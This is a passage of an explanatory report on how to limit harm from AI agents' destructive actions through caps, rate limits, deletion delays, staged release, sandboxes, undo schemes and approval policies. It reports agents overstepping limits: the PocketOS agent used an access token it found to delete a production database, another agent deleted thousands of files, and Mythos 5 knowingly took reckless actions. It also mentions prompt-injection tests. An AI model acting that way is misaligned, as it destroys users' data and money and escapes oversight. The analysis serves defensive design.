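Developers publish a system card with each major model, a report on its abilities and the results of safety tests. Some of these tests give a model a task in which a destructive shortcut is available. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, in 8.2%, and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. (The last figure has nothing to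 do with the 0.8% of irreversible calls.)

Later cards report similar results, with some exceptions. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the model as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It says Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internal workings indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data.

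The developers ran these tests themselves, and a model can behave differently when it takes a situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did with the package. But the failure rate fell by a factor of about 30 from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and at least some of that improvement probably carries over to ordinary use. The number of failures also depends on how often people put a model in such situations, so a company that gave the newer model thirty times as many opportunities to fail would see about as many failures as before.

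### Losses that turned out to be repairable

There is good evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Over 99% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be reversible, and many of the rest were probably emails that somebody wanted to send. Newer models tend to be more careful. The year's best-known loss was also less final than it first seemed. Crane believed for two days that his newest data were gone, but Railway recovered the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, still lists significant data loss. Lobstar Wilde's wallet reportedly rose above $300,000 within days because of trading fees from people who had heard about the mistake.

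This is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every tool call, but the harmless calls in the sample were harmless because of what they did, not their speed.

Railway could restore the database because it kept copies off-site, and Yue could probably restore her emails because the commands moved them to the trash. In both cases, someone other than the agent had arranged this before the agent acted. The developer who lost 48,218 files had not kept a copy of his project on another company's server, as far as his post shows, and commenters on Reddit told him he should have.

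## Undo, delay and limits for agent actions

An agent has no natural limits on the harm it can do, but people can build some in advance. Railway kept off-site copies, and helicopter designers restrict how far an actuator can travel. Most of what keeps a fast control loop's effects small in a plant has a rough counterpart in software.

| In a plant | In software | Term of the harm formula that it limits | Main cost |
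|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an actuator can travel only so far | Caps on what an agent may access or spend | $c$ and $N$ | Legitimate work stops at the cap |
| A top speed for the actuator | A limit on actions per minute | $r$ | Large routine jobs take longer |
| Inertia: heavy things take time to move | A delay before an action becomes final | $R$ | Wanted actions wait too |
| Weak links between parts | Sandboxes and staged release | Reach, which scales the whole sum | Somebody has to build and watch the stages |

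Unlike the physical limit on a helicopter's actuator, a software limit applies only to actions that pass through the program enforcing it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not stop PocketOS's agent because the agent sent its request by a route that the delay did not cover.

### Caps on access and spending

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's customers can choose whether an access token works for everything in the account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project, such as staging. An outside application can also ask a user to grant it particular permissions. If PocketOS's agent had found a token that worked only for staging, Railway would probably have refused the request to delete a production volume.

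Railway now steers agents towards a connection that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects, and the agent gets short-lived access to a fixed set of tools. These limits restrict how much the agent can damage, but it could still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that it can't go rogue is too strong.

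Money is easier to cap than access because it comes in units. Suppose that Lobstar Wilde, the trading agent that gave away its whole holding, had been unable to send more than $500 at a time. The $300 gift would have gone through and the mistaken transfer would have failed. But a limit on each payment does nothing about repetition, as MCAS showed with the stabiliser. At one payment a second, the agent could still have lost $30,000 in a minute. With a cap $a$ on each payment and a cap $B$ on the day's total, the loss after a time $T$ is at most

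$$\min(a\,r\,T,\ B).$$

If $B$ is $2,000, the agent can lose at most $2,000 a day, even if nobody is watching, but it also stops working after four legitimate gifts of $500.

Few other kinds of harm have a unit like this. A cap of 100 deleted files applies equally to 100 temporary files and 100 chapters of a thesis, and one email to the wrong person can do more damage than a thousand newsletters. For such actions, limiting what the agent can reach is more useful than limiting how much it can do.

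### Limits on speed

A rate limit usually lets a program take a few actions at once and then holds it to a steady pace. If the program may take $b$ actions immediately and $\rho$ per second after that, then in a time $T$ it can take at most

$$n(T) = b + \rho T.$$

The developer who lost 48,218 files to Claude Code lost about 470 a second. With a burst allowance of $b$ = 100 deletions and a rate limit of $\rho$ = 10 per second, he would have lost at most 200 files in the first ten seconds, instead of about 4,700. The 7,300 deletions he wanted would have taken 12 minutes instead of about 16 seconds.

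A rate limit has to count the effects of an agent's actions, such as files deleted, because an agent can delete thousands of files with a single command. A limit on tool calls would count that command as one action and let it run. Only the file system, or another component that registers each deletion, could slow it down. A rate limit also does not prevent a single large change, such as deleting a volume. Like the slow trim actuators of a helicopter, it only provides time, which is useful if a person or another program uses it.

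### Delay before an action is final

The gap in Railway's delay had already affected a customer before PocketOS. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent because it had not gone through the website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that deleted volumes now remain recoverable for 48 hours, whether or not the deletion goes through the website. The company also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

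If a deletion becomes final after a window $W$, the data survive as long as

$$T_d + T_s < W,$$

where $T_d$ and $T_s$ are again the time to notice the mistake and the time to stop it. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have covered him nearly 300 times over. It is less generous at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday, and staff who start at nine on Monday find out 15 hours too late. The window also protects only the data. If the database goes offline when the countdown starts, its users lose service at once.

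Two threads on Railway's forum show how a grace period before deletion can inconvenience users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user could not reinstall a deleted service because its old volume still counted towards their storage allowance, and was told that users cannot force the deletion early. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed, and kept repeating the command. In control terms, this user was an outer loop that gave a new command before the inner loop had carried out the last one. An agent might make the same mistake and then look for a more drastic way to delete the data.

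The delay is useful partly because it is rigid. According to a reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), the window cannot be shortened, even by staff, so an agent with a powerful token can't skip it either. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a longer window at Roboflow, which makes image recognition software. Deleted projects stay in a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately. Whether the 30 days protect anyone from an agent depends on whether the agent has permission to do the same.

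Inertia slows every change to a grid's frequency, harmful or not. A software delay can apply only to deletions, so it interferes less with harmless actions. But delay defeats the purpose of some actions, such as security updates.

### Staged release

Cloudflare's network delivers pages for millions of websites and blocks attacks on them. It failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025 and for about 25 minutes on 5 December, when the failure affected 28% of the applications behind it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the immediate cause both times was a configuration change that the company had sent to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. The November change was an automatic update to the system that tells bots from people. In December, Cloudflare hurriedly changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular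 framework for building websites.

Cloudflare, like CrowdStrike, released new software gradually but changed settings quickly. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system reversed the release automatically if it detected a problem. A settings change reached 90% of the servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that this speed was often useful but rarely necessary.

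In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the repair. Most internal configuration changes now spread in stages, with the same monitoring and automatic reversal as software. If a server receives settings that it can't read, it keeps using the last good ones. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One of these services, which runs customers' own programs, went through more than 50 staged releases in seven days, so staged releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare predicts that a faulty release of that service would now reach only a small percentage of its free customers before the system reversed it, but it gives no example of a comparable fault since.

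If a staged rollout first reaches a share $f$ of the machines and the fault shows up before the second stage, the damage is $f$ times what releasing to every machine at once would have caused. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. With a first stage of 1% and a pause long enough to notice the fault, it would have crashed about 85,000.

Crashes are the easiest faults to notice. If an agent publishes software that miscalculates tax without crashing, every stage of the release looks healthy and the error reaches everyone. For monitoring, each team also has to decide beforehand which measurements indicate failure and how long to wait, and a strict threshold produces false alarms. Customers in the last stage of a security fix stay exposed for longer. Free customers, who go first, take most of the risk of a faulty release.

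Safety measures can also slow the correction. In both outages, Cloudflare's access controls kept its own staff from the tools they needed, partly because some of those tools ran on the network that had failed. This lengthened $T_s$. The company has since built emergency access for 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can act without affecting anything outside it. An agent can repair a copy of the code or try a change on a copy of a database, and a person can look at the result before it replaces the original. Every mistake inside a good sandbox can be undone, because its operator can restore the whole environment from a saved copy.

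Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION*, use rollback to let an agent learn from its mistakes. Before each action, their system saves the state of the environment and the agent's recent history. From time to time, or when the agent requests it, a model reviews the work. If it judges that the agent has gone wrong, the system returns to the latest saved point at which the problem is absent. A separate memory keeps what the agent learned on the abandoned path but leaves out claims about the environment's current state, because a memory of creating a file, for instance, would mislead the agent if the rollback had removed that file. On three sets of long tasks, the system raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

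The method requires an environment that the system can restore completely, but real work usually has to leave the sandbox at some point, as when tested code goes to customers or a finished letter goes to its recipient. The sandbox helps considerably by delaying the irreversible step and gathering everything in one place for a check, but it does not make that step reversible.

Sandboxes can also fail to contain an agent's actions. Anthropic's hacking tests had an open connection to the internet, and the test copy that Claude Code deleted was connected to the developer's live files.

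### Compensation, from databases to agents

Database engineers faced a version of the undo problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, the database typically locks the records involved until the transaction ends. This works for transactions that take a few milliseconds, but Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) pointed out in *SAGAS* that transactions lasting hours or days, such as producing a bank's monthly statements or processing insurance claims, delay shorter ones.

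Their solution was to split the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction $T_i$ takes effect as soon as it finishes and releases its records. For each one, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the saga fails after step $j$, the database runs

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

If a travel company has booked a flight and a hotel and finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel before the flight, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The drawback of a saga is that others can see the intermediate steps. While the company looks for a car, another traveller may find the hotel full and book elsewhere, and the later cancellation does not undo that booking.

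Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the same idea to an agent whose user changes their mind halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file and deleting it again is their example.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee.
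- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. A settled payment belongs here.

Zhai and colleagues describe their first class as actions without any effect on the world. That is the useful definition, but "idempotent" is an unfortunate name for it. By the paper's own formula, an idempotent action has the same effect done twice as done once, so deleting a file counts as idempotent.

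They conclude that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are. If a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, undoing a reversible action is easy, compensating for a compensable one always involves some loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full. Better planning by the model can't change this once the agent has acted, though a better planner could leave the irreversible steps until last.

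Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result depends on the sorting being right. They also state a corollary, which doesn't hold in general because it assumes that the agent uses all its tools equally often. They define a task's reversibility ratio $\rho$ (unrelated to the rate limit above) as the share of the available tools in the first two classes, and expect an agent that takes $n$ steps to take at least $(1-\rho)n$ steps with unavoidable costs. If two of ten tools fall outside those classes, that would be 20 steps in every hundred. But an agent that reads files 99 times and sends one email takes only one such step.

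When an instruction changes, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new instruction. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes that action and everything after it, and replans the rest. Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, since going back further would discard good work and going back less far would leave the conflict in place. The proof compares only methods that return to a single point. If the agent booked the wrong hotel in step 3 and the right concert ticket in step 7, the method cancels both and pays both fees, whereas a person would cancel only the hotel. The published algorithm also undoes steps from oldest to newest, the reverse of the order used in a saga. This order would cause trouble wherever a later step depends on an earlier one.

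The test used simulated tools in 1,008 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as planning an event or arranging a trip. Partway through, the user asked for something that contradicted what the agent had already done, such as an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner. A separate model then scored the result from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Average score | Completed steps thrown away | Text processed (thousand tokens) |
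|---|---|---|---|
| Know it from the beginning (an ideal) | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than starting again, and the two methods' scores did not differ significantly. Discarding fewer steps matters if each one is a booking with a cancellation fee. It did not save computing, since returning to the conflict processed about 17% more text than a complete restart. Its advantage over carrying on despite the conflict was not very large either. It scored about 0.3 higher with DeepSeek-V3 and only 0.03 higher with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The tools were simulated, so every undo worked as labelled.

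### How well undo works in practice

Waghmare and Sufi tested some real undo procedures. They sorted tools into five classes using their three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back and no outside observer. They suggested a policy for each class and applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 collections that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

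| Class | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 (62.1%) | Act freely |
| Restorable | 31 (5.8%) | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | 18 (3.4%) | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover, for instance only with another person's help | 39 (7.3%) | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | Never without a person's authorisation |

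The fourth class, which has no counterpart in Zhai and colleagues' scheme, fits PocketOS's database because only Railway could restore it. The software classes each tool by its most serious effect and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that have an effect are in the last class. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because agents use some tools far more often than others.

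The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi rated 148 of the tools himself. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were more serious for 67 and were less serious for six. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, he agreed on one and put the other 30 in more serious classes, rating five of them irreversible. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

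The match rate of about half is hard to interpret. Sufi is one of the scheme's two authors. An AI system proposed 139 of his ratings, which he approved in batches, and one of its suggestions overlooked that a browser search tool can also write its results to a file. The sample included every restorable and compensable tool but only a fraction of the harmless ones, so it leans towards difficult cases. The safest conclusion is that the middle classes are much less settled than the classes at either end.

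Toolmakers can also label their tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two agreed on 363. The hints have no label for compensable tools, and ten tools labeled irreversible in the draft had read-only hints.

The study's small experiments on recovery are its most useful part. In one, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed either another paragraph or the same line. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful procedure left the file for a person to sort out if it had changed since the agent's edit. This preserved the colleague's work every time but did not remove the agent's edit. A third procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit in the four trials where the changes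 were in separate paragraphs, and left the other four to a person.

Suppose an agent changes the state from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and the state is $x_2$ when somebody tries to undo the change. The condition behind these results is that writing back $x_0$ is safe only if $x_2 = x_1$. Otherwise, restoring $x_0$ also erases the later changes that turned $x_1$ into $x_2$. If other people edit a document at random, $\lambda$ times an hour on average, the chance that nobody has touched it after $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At two edits an hour, that is 37% after half an hour and 2% after two hours. At that rate, even if a complete copy of the old version is kept for years, simply restoring it after a few hours would probably erase other people's edits.

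In the experiments with Git, the usual command for undoing the last commit worked when the agent's commit was the most recent. If a colleague had committed since, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. In another test, the agent committed partway through a merge. Undoing that commit restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished.

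The name of a tool that closes a browser tab doesn't show whether the action can be undone. Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. Waghmare and Sufi chose these few cases to test particular claims about recovery. Their experiments show that an undo command can succeed and still leave someone worse off, but they don't estimate how often undo fails.

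### Refusing what has no inverse

*POLAR* describes a check that looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, a person who knows the field first writes down which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, the software uses these rules and the current state of the database to try to assemble a sequence of steps that would restore the earlier state.

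Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the rule-writer's confidence in the rule. A step that only compensates scores

$$w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}}),$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores zero. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step, and the software refuses the call if the result is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a step that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, and one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails. Because only the weakest step counts, a sequence of a hundred steps that each lose 10% scores the same as a single one. The score therefore misses accumulation, the weakness that made MCAS dangerous.

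Kang, Cho and their co-workers tested POLAR on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Agents completed their tasks correctly more often with POLAR in eight of the 18 combinations. In the airline simulation, the success rates of four of the weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop simulation, the strongest models did much worse with POLAR, and GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

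The blocked calls suggest why. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges. Customers ask for these, even though they are irreversible. A check based only on reversibility can't distinguish a return the customer wants from one the agent has misunderstood.

Another result casts doubt on whether searching for inverses helps. In one variant, the researchers kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline had no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the result still improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, a difference well within chance. For weak models, at least, the gain may come from refusing a lot, and the researchers concede that they have not shown POLAR to be better than a blanket refusal. They also note that completing tasks is not the same as preventing harm, and they did not measure whether POLAR prevents harm.

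### What approval costs

Software can ask a person instead of refusing an action. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often it would have to ask by counting the calls at which a given policy would have paused in recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half the runs came from the same customer-service tests that POLAR used, and the rest came from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an agent.

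| Policy | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before the most serious actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask by reversibility, and also before sending anything out once the agent has read data | 29 | 1,904 |

The policy based on reversibility caught all 29 attacks, 11 more than the simpler rule, and made nine more approval requests. All 11 extra attacks went through web page fetches. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can carry information to the site's owner. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching as ordinary reading, the policy caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. The 29 attacks come from a set of 47 successful ones, and the other 18 were left out because nobody could say which action was responsible. No person saw any of the approval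 requests, so "caught" means that a person would have had the chance to refuse.

The 1,904 requests would interrupt harmless work often, at about 1.6 per run, or more than one in every five calls. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, 651 would have paused at least once. Asking only before the most serious actions would remove about 43% of the requests but miss two thirds of the attacks. Waghmare and Sufi also let the agent act without asking wherever a saved copy could restore a private file. This removed only one request from the harmless runs, because customer service involves few such files. They did not test whether an approved budget for compensable actions would remove more.

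An approval request is worth its cost under nearly the same condition as a protective trip. Let $C$ be the cost of the interruption, $p$ the chance that the action is a mistake, $H$ the harm it would do, and $q$ the chance that the person spots it. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,H > C.$$

Thirty seconds of someone's time at €40 an hour costs €0.33. If one action in a thousand is a mistake and the person spots half of the mistakes, asking for approval is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than about €670 of harm. A wrongly edited draft does far less harm than that, and losing a company's database does far more. People also stop reading requests as they multiply, which lowers the fraction of mistakes they spot, $q$, so every unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective.

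Prisma, which makes database software, moved away from simple confirmation prompts for this reason. Its program used to warn that it was about to erase all data and wait for the user to type one letter. Prisma says that when a later version detects an agent, it refuses to run the most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. The company considers even this insufficient and says it wants a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action at all. It was promoting its next version when it said this.

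### What nothing restores

None of these mechanisms can make a person forget what they have learned, so Waghmare and Sufi class every deliberate delivery of information to outsiders as irreversible. Their rules let a company move some actions to a milder class by saving a copy first, but they never allow this for disclosures.

A deletion can be repaired from a single surviving copy, but a disclosure lasts until every copy is gone, which the sender usually can't check. Compensation sometimes helps, as when a company replaces a leaked password within minutes, but it doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with the password. Some leaked information, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced.

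The boundary is hard to draw in everyday work. When an agent edits a shared document, the software may automatically email everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi judge such an edit by whether someone can restore the document, and ignore the notification. A stricter reviewer would call the edit a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Only limits that apply before information gets out help against leaks. An agent with access to one customer's record can leak only that record, and an agent that can send messages only to an approved list of addresses can't leak it to a stranger. A short delay on outgoing email gives the user a chance to cancel. These limits also restrict ordinary work, particularly for an agent whose job is to read widely and write to many people.

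Other effects outlast an undo, such as the day Crane lost to rebuilding bookings. Undo can also create a new mistake if it restores only part of the world. Suppose software returns an agent to a point before it sent a payment. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, but the recipient still has the money, so the agent may pay again. One remedy, which Waghmare and Sufi mention from earlier work, is to keep a record of irreversible effects outside the saved state and check it before the agent repeats a step.

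## Which parts of layered control carry over to AI agents

If the speed of an AI agent's actions doesn't by itself justify skipping approval, a company that runs agents needs another way to decide which actions a person should approve first. Proposed methods differ mainly in how much they borrow from control engineering.

### Sorting actions by consequence

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly keeps the two speeds of layered control but assigns actions to them by a different rule. On the fast path, an agent acts without waiting, within preset limits. For example, it may fetch data from approved sources or use tools within its permissions. On the slow path, the agent waits for a check before taking actions that are irreversible or that cross a trust boundary, such as those that affect outside users or involve regulated data.

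The article argues against checking every step because delays add up over a long task, the checking system becomes a single point of failure, and impatient teams start to bypass it. This resembles the rival explanation from the first section, that nobody approves fast actions because there is no time. But the article uses lack of time only to show that approving everything is impractical. It uses reversibility and trust boundaries to decide which actions may go ahead. The article cites no measurements, so the drawbacks it describes are plausible but untested.

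If an agent starts to go wrong on the fast path, the article recommends narrowing its limits, for instance by taking away some of its tools, instead of stopping it. A control engineer would call this reducing the loop's authority. Narrower limits affect only later actions, so the article reserves direct interruption for harm that is immediate or irreversible.

*CASEL* (2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure that runs before each tool call. The software estimates the chance $p$ that the call is wrong and the harm $c$ it would do, and multiplies them to get the risk. If the request is unclear, the agent asks the user, and if its information may be out of date, it checks again. If the risk is above a set threshold, the agent may not act directly.

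Reversibility separately determines which options the procedure gives the agent. The agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox first, but not an irreversible commitment. For irreversible and compensable actions, it can also ask a person to approve. Acting directly is an option for every class of action, so an irreversible call can still run without approval if its estimated risk is low. PocketOS's agent thought it was deleting a test volume, and a risk estimate based on that belief could have been low too.

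### An accounts agent

Suppose a small company has an agent that handles its suppliers' invoices and can take six actions. If the company used speed to decide which actions need approval, it might let those that take less than a second run freely and have a person approve the rest. The times are rough figures for illustration.

| Action | Time taken | If speed decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.2 seconds | Runs freely |
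| Edit a ledger entry | 0.3 seconds | Runs freely |
| Send the reply | 0.5 seconds | Runs freely |
| Read an invoice | 2 seconds | Needs approval |
| Pay €200 | 5 seconds | Needs approval |
| Draft a reply | 15 seconds | Needs approval |

The next table scores the same actions on the five properties from the second section, starting with the least serious.

| Action | Size | Growth | Persistence | Reach | Undoing |
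|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | None | None | None | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Draft a reply | One text | None | Until someone deletes it | Nobody | Yes |
| Edit a ledger entry | One figure | Later reports repeat the error | Until someone corrects it | The company | Yes, if the ledger keeps the old figure |
| Pay €200 | €200 | None | Permanent | One supplier | Only with the supplier's help |
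| Send the reply | One message | The supplier may act on it | Permanent | One supplier | No, only a correction |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A few digits | Every later payment follows them | Until someone notices | The supplier and whoever owns the new account | The record yes, the payments perhaps not |

This suggests three layers. In the first, the agent can read invoices, draft replies and edit the ledger on its own, as long as the ledger keeps old figures. In the second, it can pay €200 within a daily cap, and send replies after a short delay in which someone can cancel them. In the third, it can't change bank details until a person has phoned the supplier on a number the company already has. Only the ledger edit is in the layer it would be in if actions were sorted by speed.

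Changing the bank details is an outer-loop decision, although it is the quickest action at a fifth of a second, because the details are a target that later payments follow. Taken alone, the change is as small and reversible as the ledger edit. But suppose the company pays this supplier €30,000 a month and a fraudster sent the new account number. If the supplier complains only after two missing payments, the company has sent €60,000 to the wrong account, 300 times the amount of the single payment.

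Which layer an action belongs in also depends on circumstances. Editing a ledger entry after the company has filed its tax return is more serious than editing it the same afternoon, and a reply with the customer list attached is a leak. O'Reilly's rule is stricter than the one here, because it would probably send every reply and payment down the slow path on the grounds that they affect outsiders.

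### Formal control theory

The layers in the accounts example rest on judgement. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues for a firmer basis, with formal control theory central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much safety research describes how particular models behaved in particular tests, so its findings are hard to generalise. Control theory has methods for proving that a system stays within limits, or for estimating how far it may stray.

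Perrier also proposes an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers: hardware, system software, AI frameworks, model architecture, training, the model's outputs, its internal workings, its safety training, groups of AI systems, and society. Grid engineers order their layers by speed, while Perrier orders these by the part of the AI system that people can measure and adjust. The stack helps to locate a safeguard, but it gives no rule for when an agent should wait.

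In Perrier's simplified example, a model's weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts, change at each step by a correction $u$ and some random noise $\xi$. A safety score $y$ is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

A filter estimates the weights from the score, and a controller uses the estimate to choose the next correction. Engineers have a standard optimal solution for linear systems. However, a large model has billions of weights, and one score measures only one combination of them. Noise in the other combinations accumulates undetected, so the estimate keeps getting worse.

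Perrier expects critics to say that AI systems are too large and unpredictable for these methods, and replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds. But robust control needs a limit on how wrong the model can be, and nobody has one for an agent's next tool call. It is easier to bound what the tools allow. The daily cap on the accounts agent's payments holds without any model of the agent, so for now control theory is more useful for setting limits around an agent than for analyzing its internal workings.

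Another criticism is that people cannot write down exactly what they want, so an optimising system will exploit the gaps in any formula they give it. Perrier answers that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for worst cases. This is a fair defence of control theory against rival methods, but it doesn't help the accounts company decide what to write down.

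### Agents that change their own controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study AI agents inside the control loops of physical systems such as vehicles and robots. They distinguish autonomy from agency. An autonomous system follows a fixed rule without outside help, as a generator does when it responds to the grid's frequency. A system with agency can change its rule while running. They describe five levels, each including the abilities of the levels before it.

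| Level | What the agent can change while running | Dynamics this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed system, with delay from sensing and computing |
| 2 | Its own parameters and memory | Behaviour that varies over time, with delay from reasoning |
| 3 | Its tool or strategy, chosen from a list set in advance | Switching between controllers, with delay in each decision |
| 4 | How its parts connect, for example by adding a planning step | Jumps in the structure of the system |
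| 5 | Its goals and its own design | A target that moves, and a design that evolves on a slower timescale |

A generator's primary response is at Level 1. An agent that picks from the tools its user has connected is at Level 3. PocketOS's agent went beyond its connected tools when it used an access token it found on the user's machine.

An engineer designing an outer loop relies on the inner loop to carry out commands by a known rule. An agent at Level 3 or above can switch strategy between commands, so it is not the kind of inner loop that timescale separation requires, however fast it runs.

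Eslami and Yu show that such a system can still be stable if it changes slowly enough. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which the plant settles when the controller stays fixed. Their condition is

$$a + g + d + \frac{\ln\nu_1}{t_1} + \frac{\ln\nu_2}{t_2} < \gamma.$$

The terms on the left account, in order, for adapting parameters, revising goals, delay, switching strategy and rearranging parts. In the last two, $t$ is the average time between changes, and $\nu$ is the largest factor by which one change can multiply the measure of the plant's deviation. Because $\gamma$ limits the sum of all five terms, an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often.

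In their simulation, each controller keeps the plant stable on its own, but switching between them too often can make it diverge. There, $\gamma$ is 0.609 per second and each switch can multiply the deviation measure by 2.2. If nothing else uses the budget, the agent must leave at least $\ln 2.2/0.609 \approx 1.3$ seconds between switches on average. In the stable run, adaptation and delay use 0.195 per second of the budget, which raises the minimum to 1.9 seconds.

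The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds its budget loses the guarantee of stability but may still be stable. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the remaining budget a reliable early indicator of instability, but one stable run and one unstable run are not enough evidence for that claim.

A wrong ledger entry does not drift back towards the right figure, so $\gamma$ is zero and the accounts agent has no safety margin to use up. The mathematics applies to agents that control things that settle by themselves or under feedback. For stored records and money, only the general lesson carries over, that an agent's freedom to change its methods reduces the safety margin.

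### A command in words

An outer loop usually sends its inner loop a number. If the target is 50 hertz and the grid is at 49.95, the error is 0.05 hertz, and any controller can calculate it several times a second. An instruction such as "pay the outstanding invoices" contains no number to compare with a measurement, so the person who gave it cannot tell from a measurement whether the agent is nearly finished or has misunderstood.

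Software can also reject an out-of-range number, such as a target of 60 hertz in Europe, but it cannot reliably screen a sentence this way. A small change in a number usually causes a small change in the response, while leaving the word "draft" out of "send me the draft reply" can lead an agent to email a supplier. An agent can also lose an instruction when its software shortens the conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

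Eslami and Yu have a term in their equations for this ambiguity. They split each message to the agent into its intended content $\bar r$ and an error of interpretation $\Delta$, so that

$$r(t) = \bar r(t) + \Delta(t),$$

and then set $\Delta$ to zero and leave it for later work. This is reasonable for a first model, but it means that their stability results assume the agent has understood its instructions.

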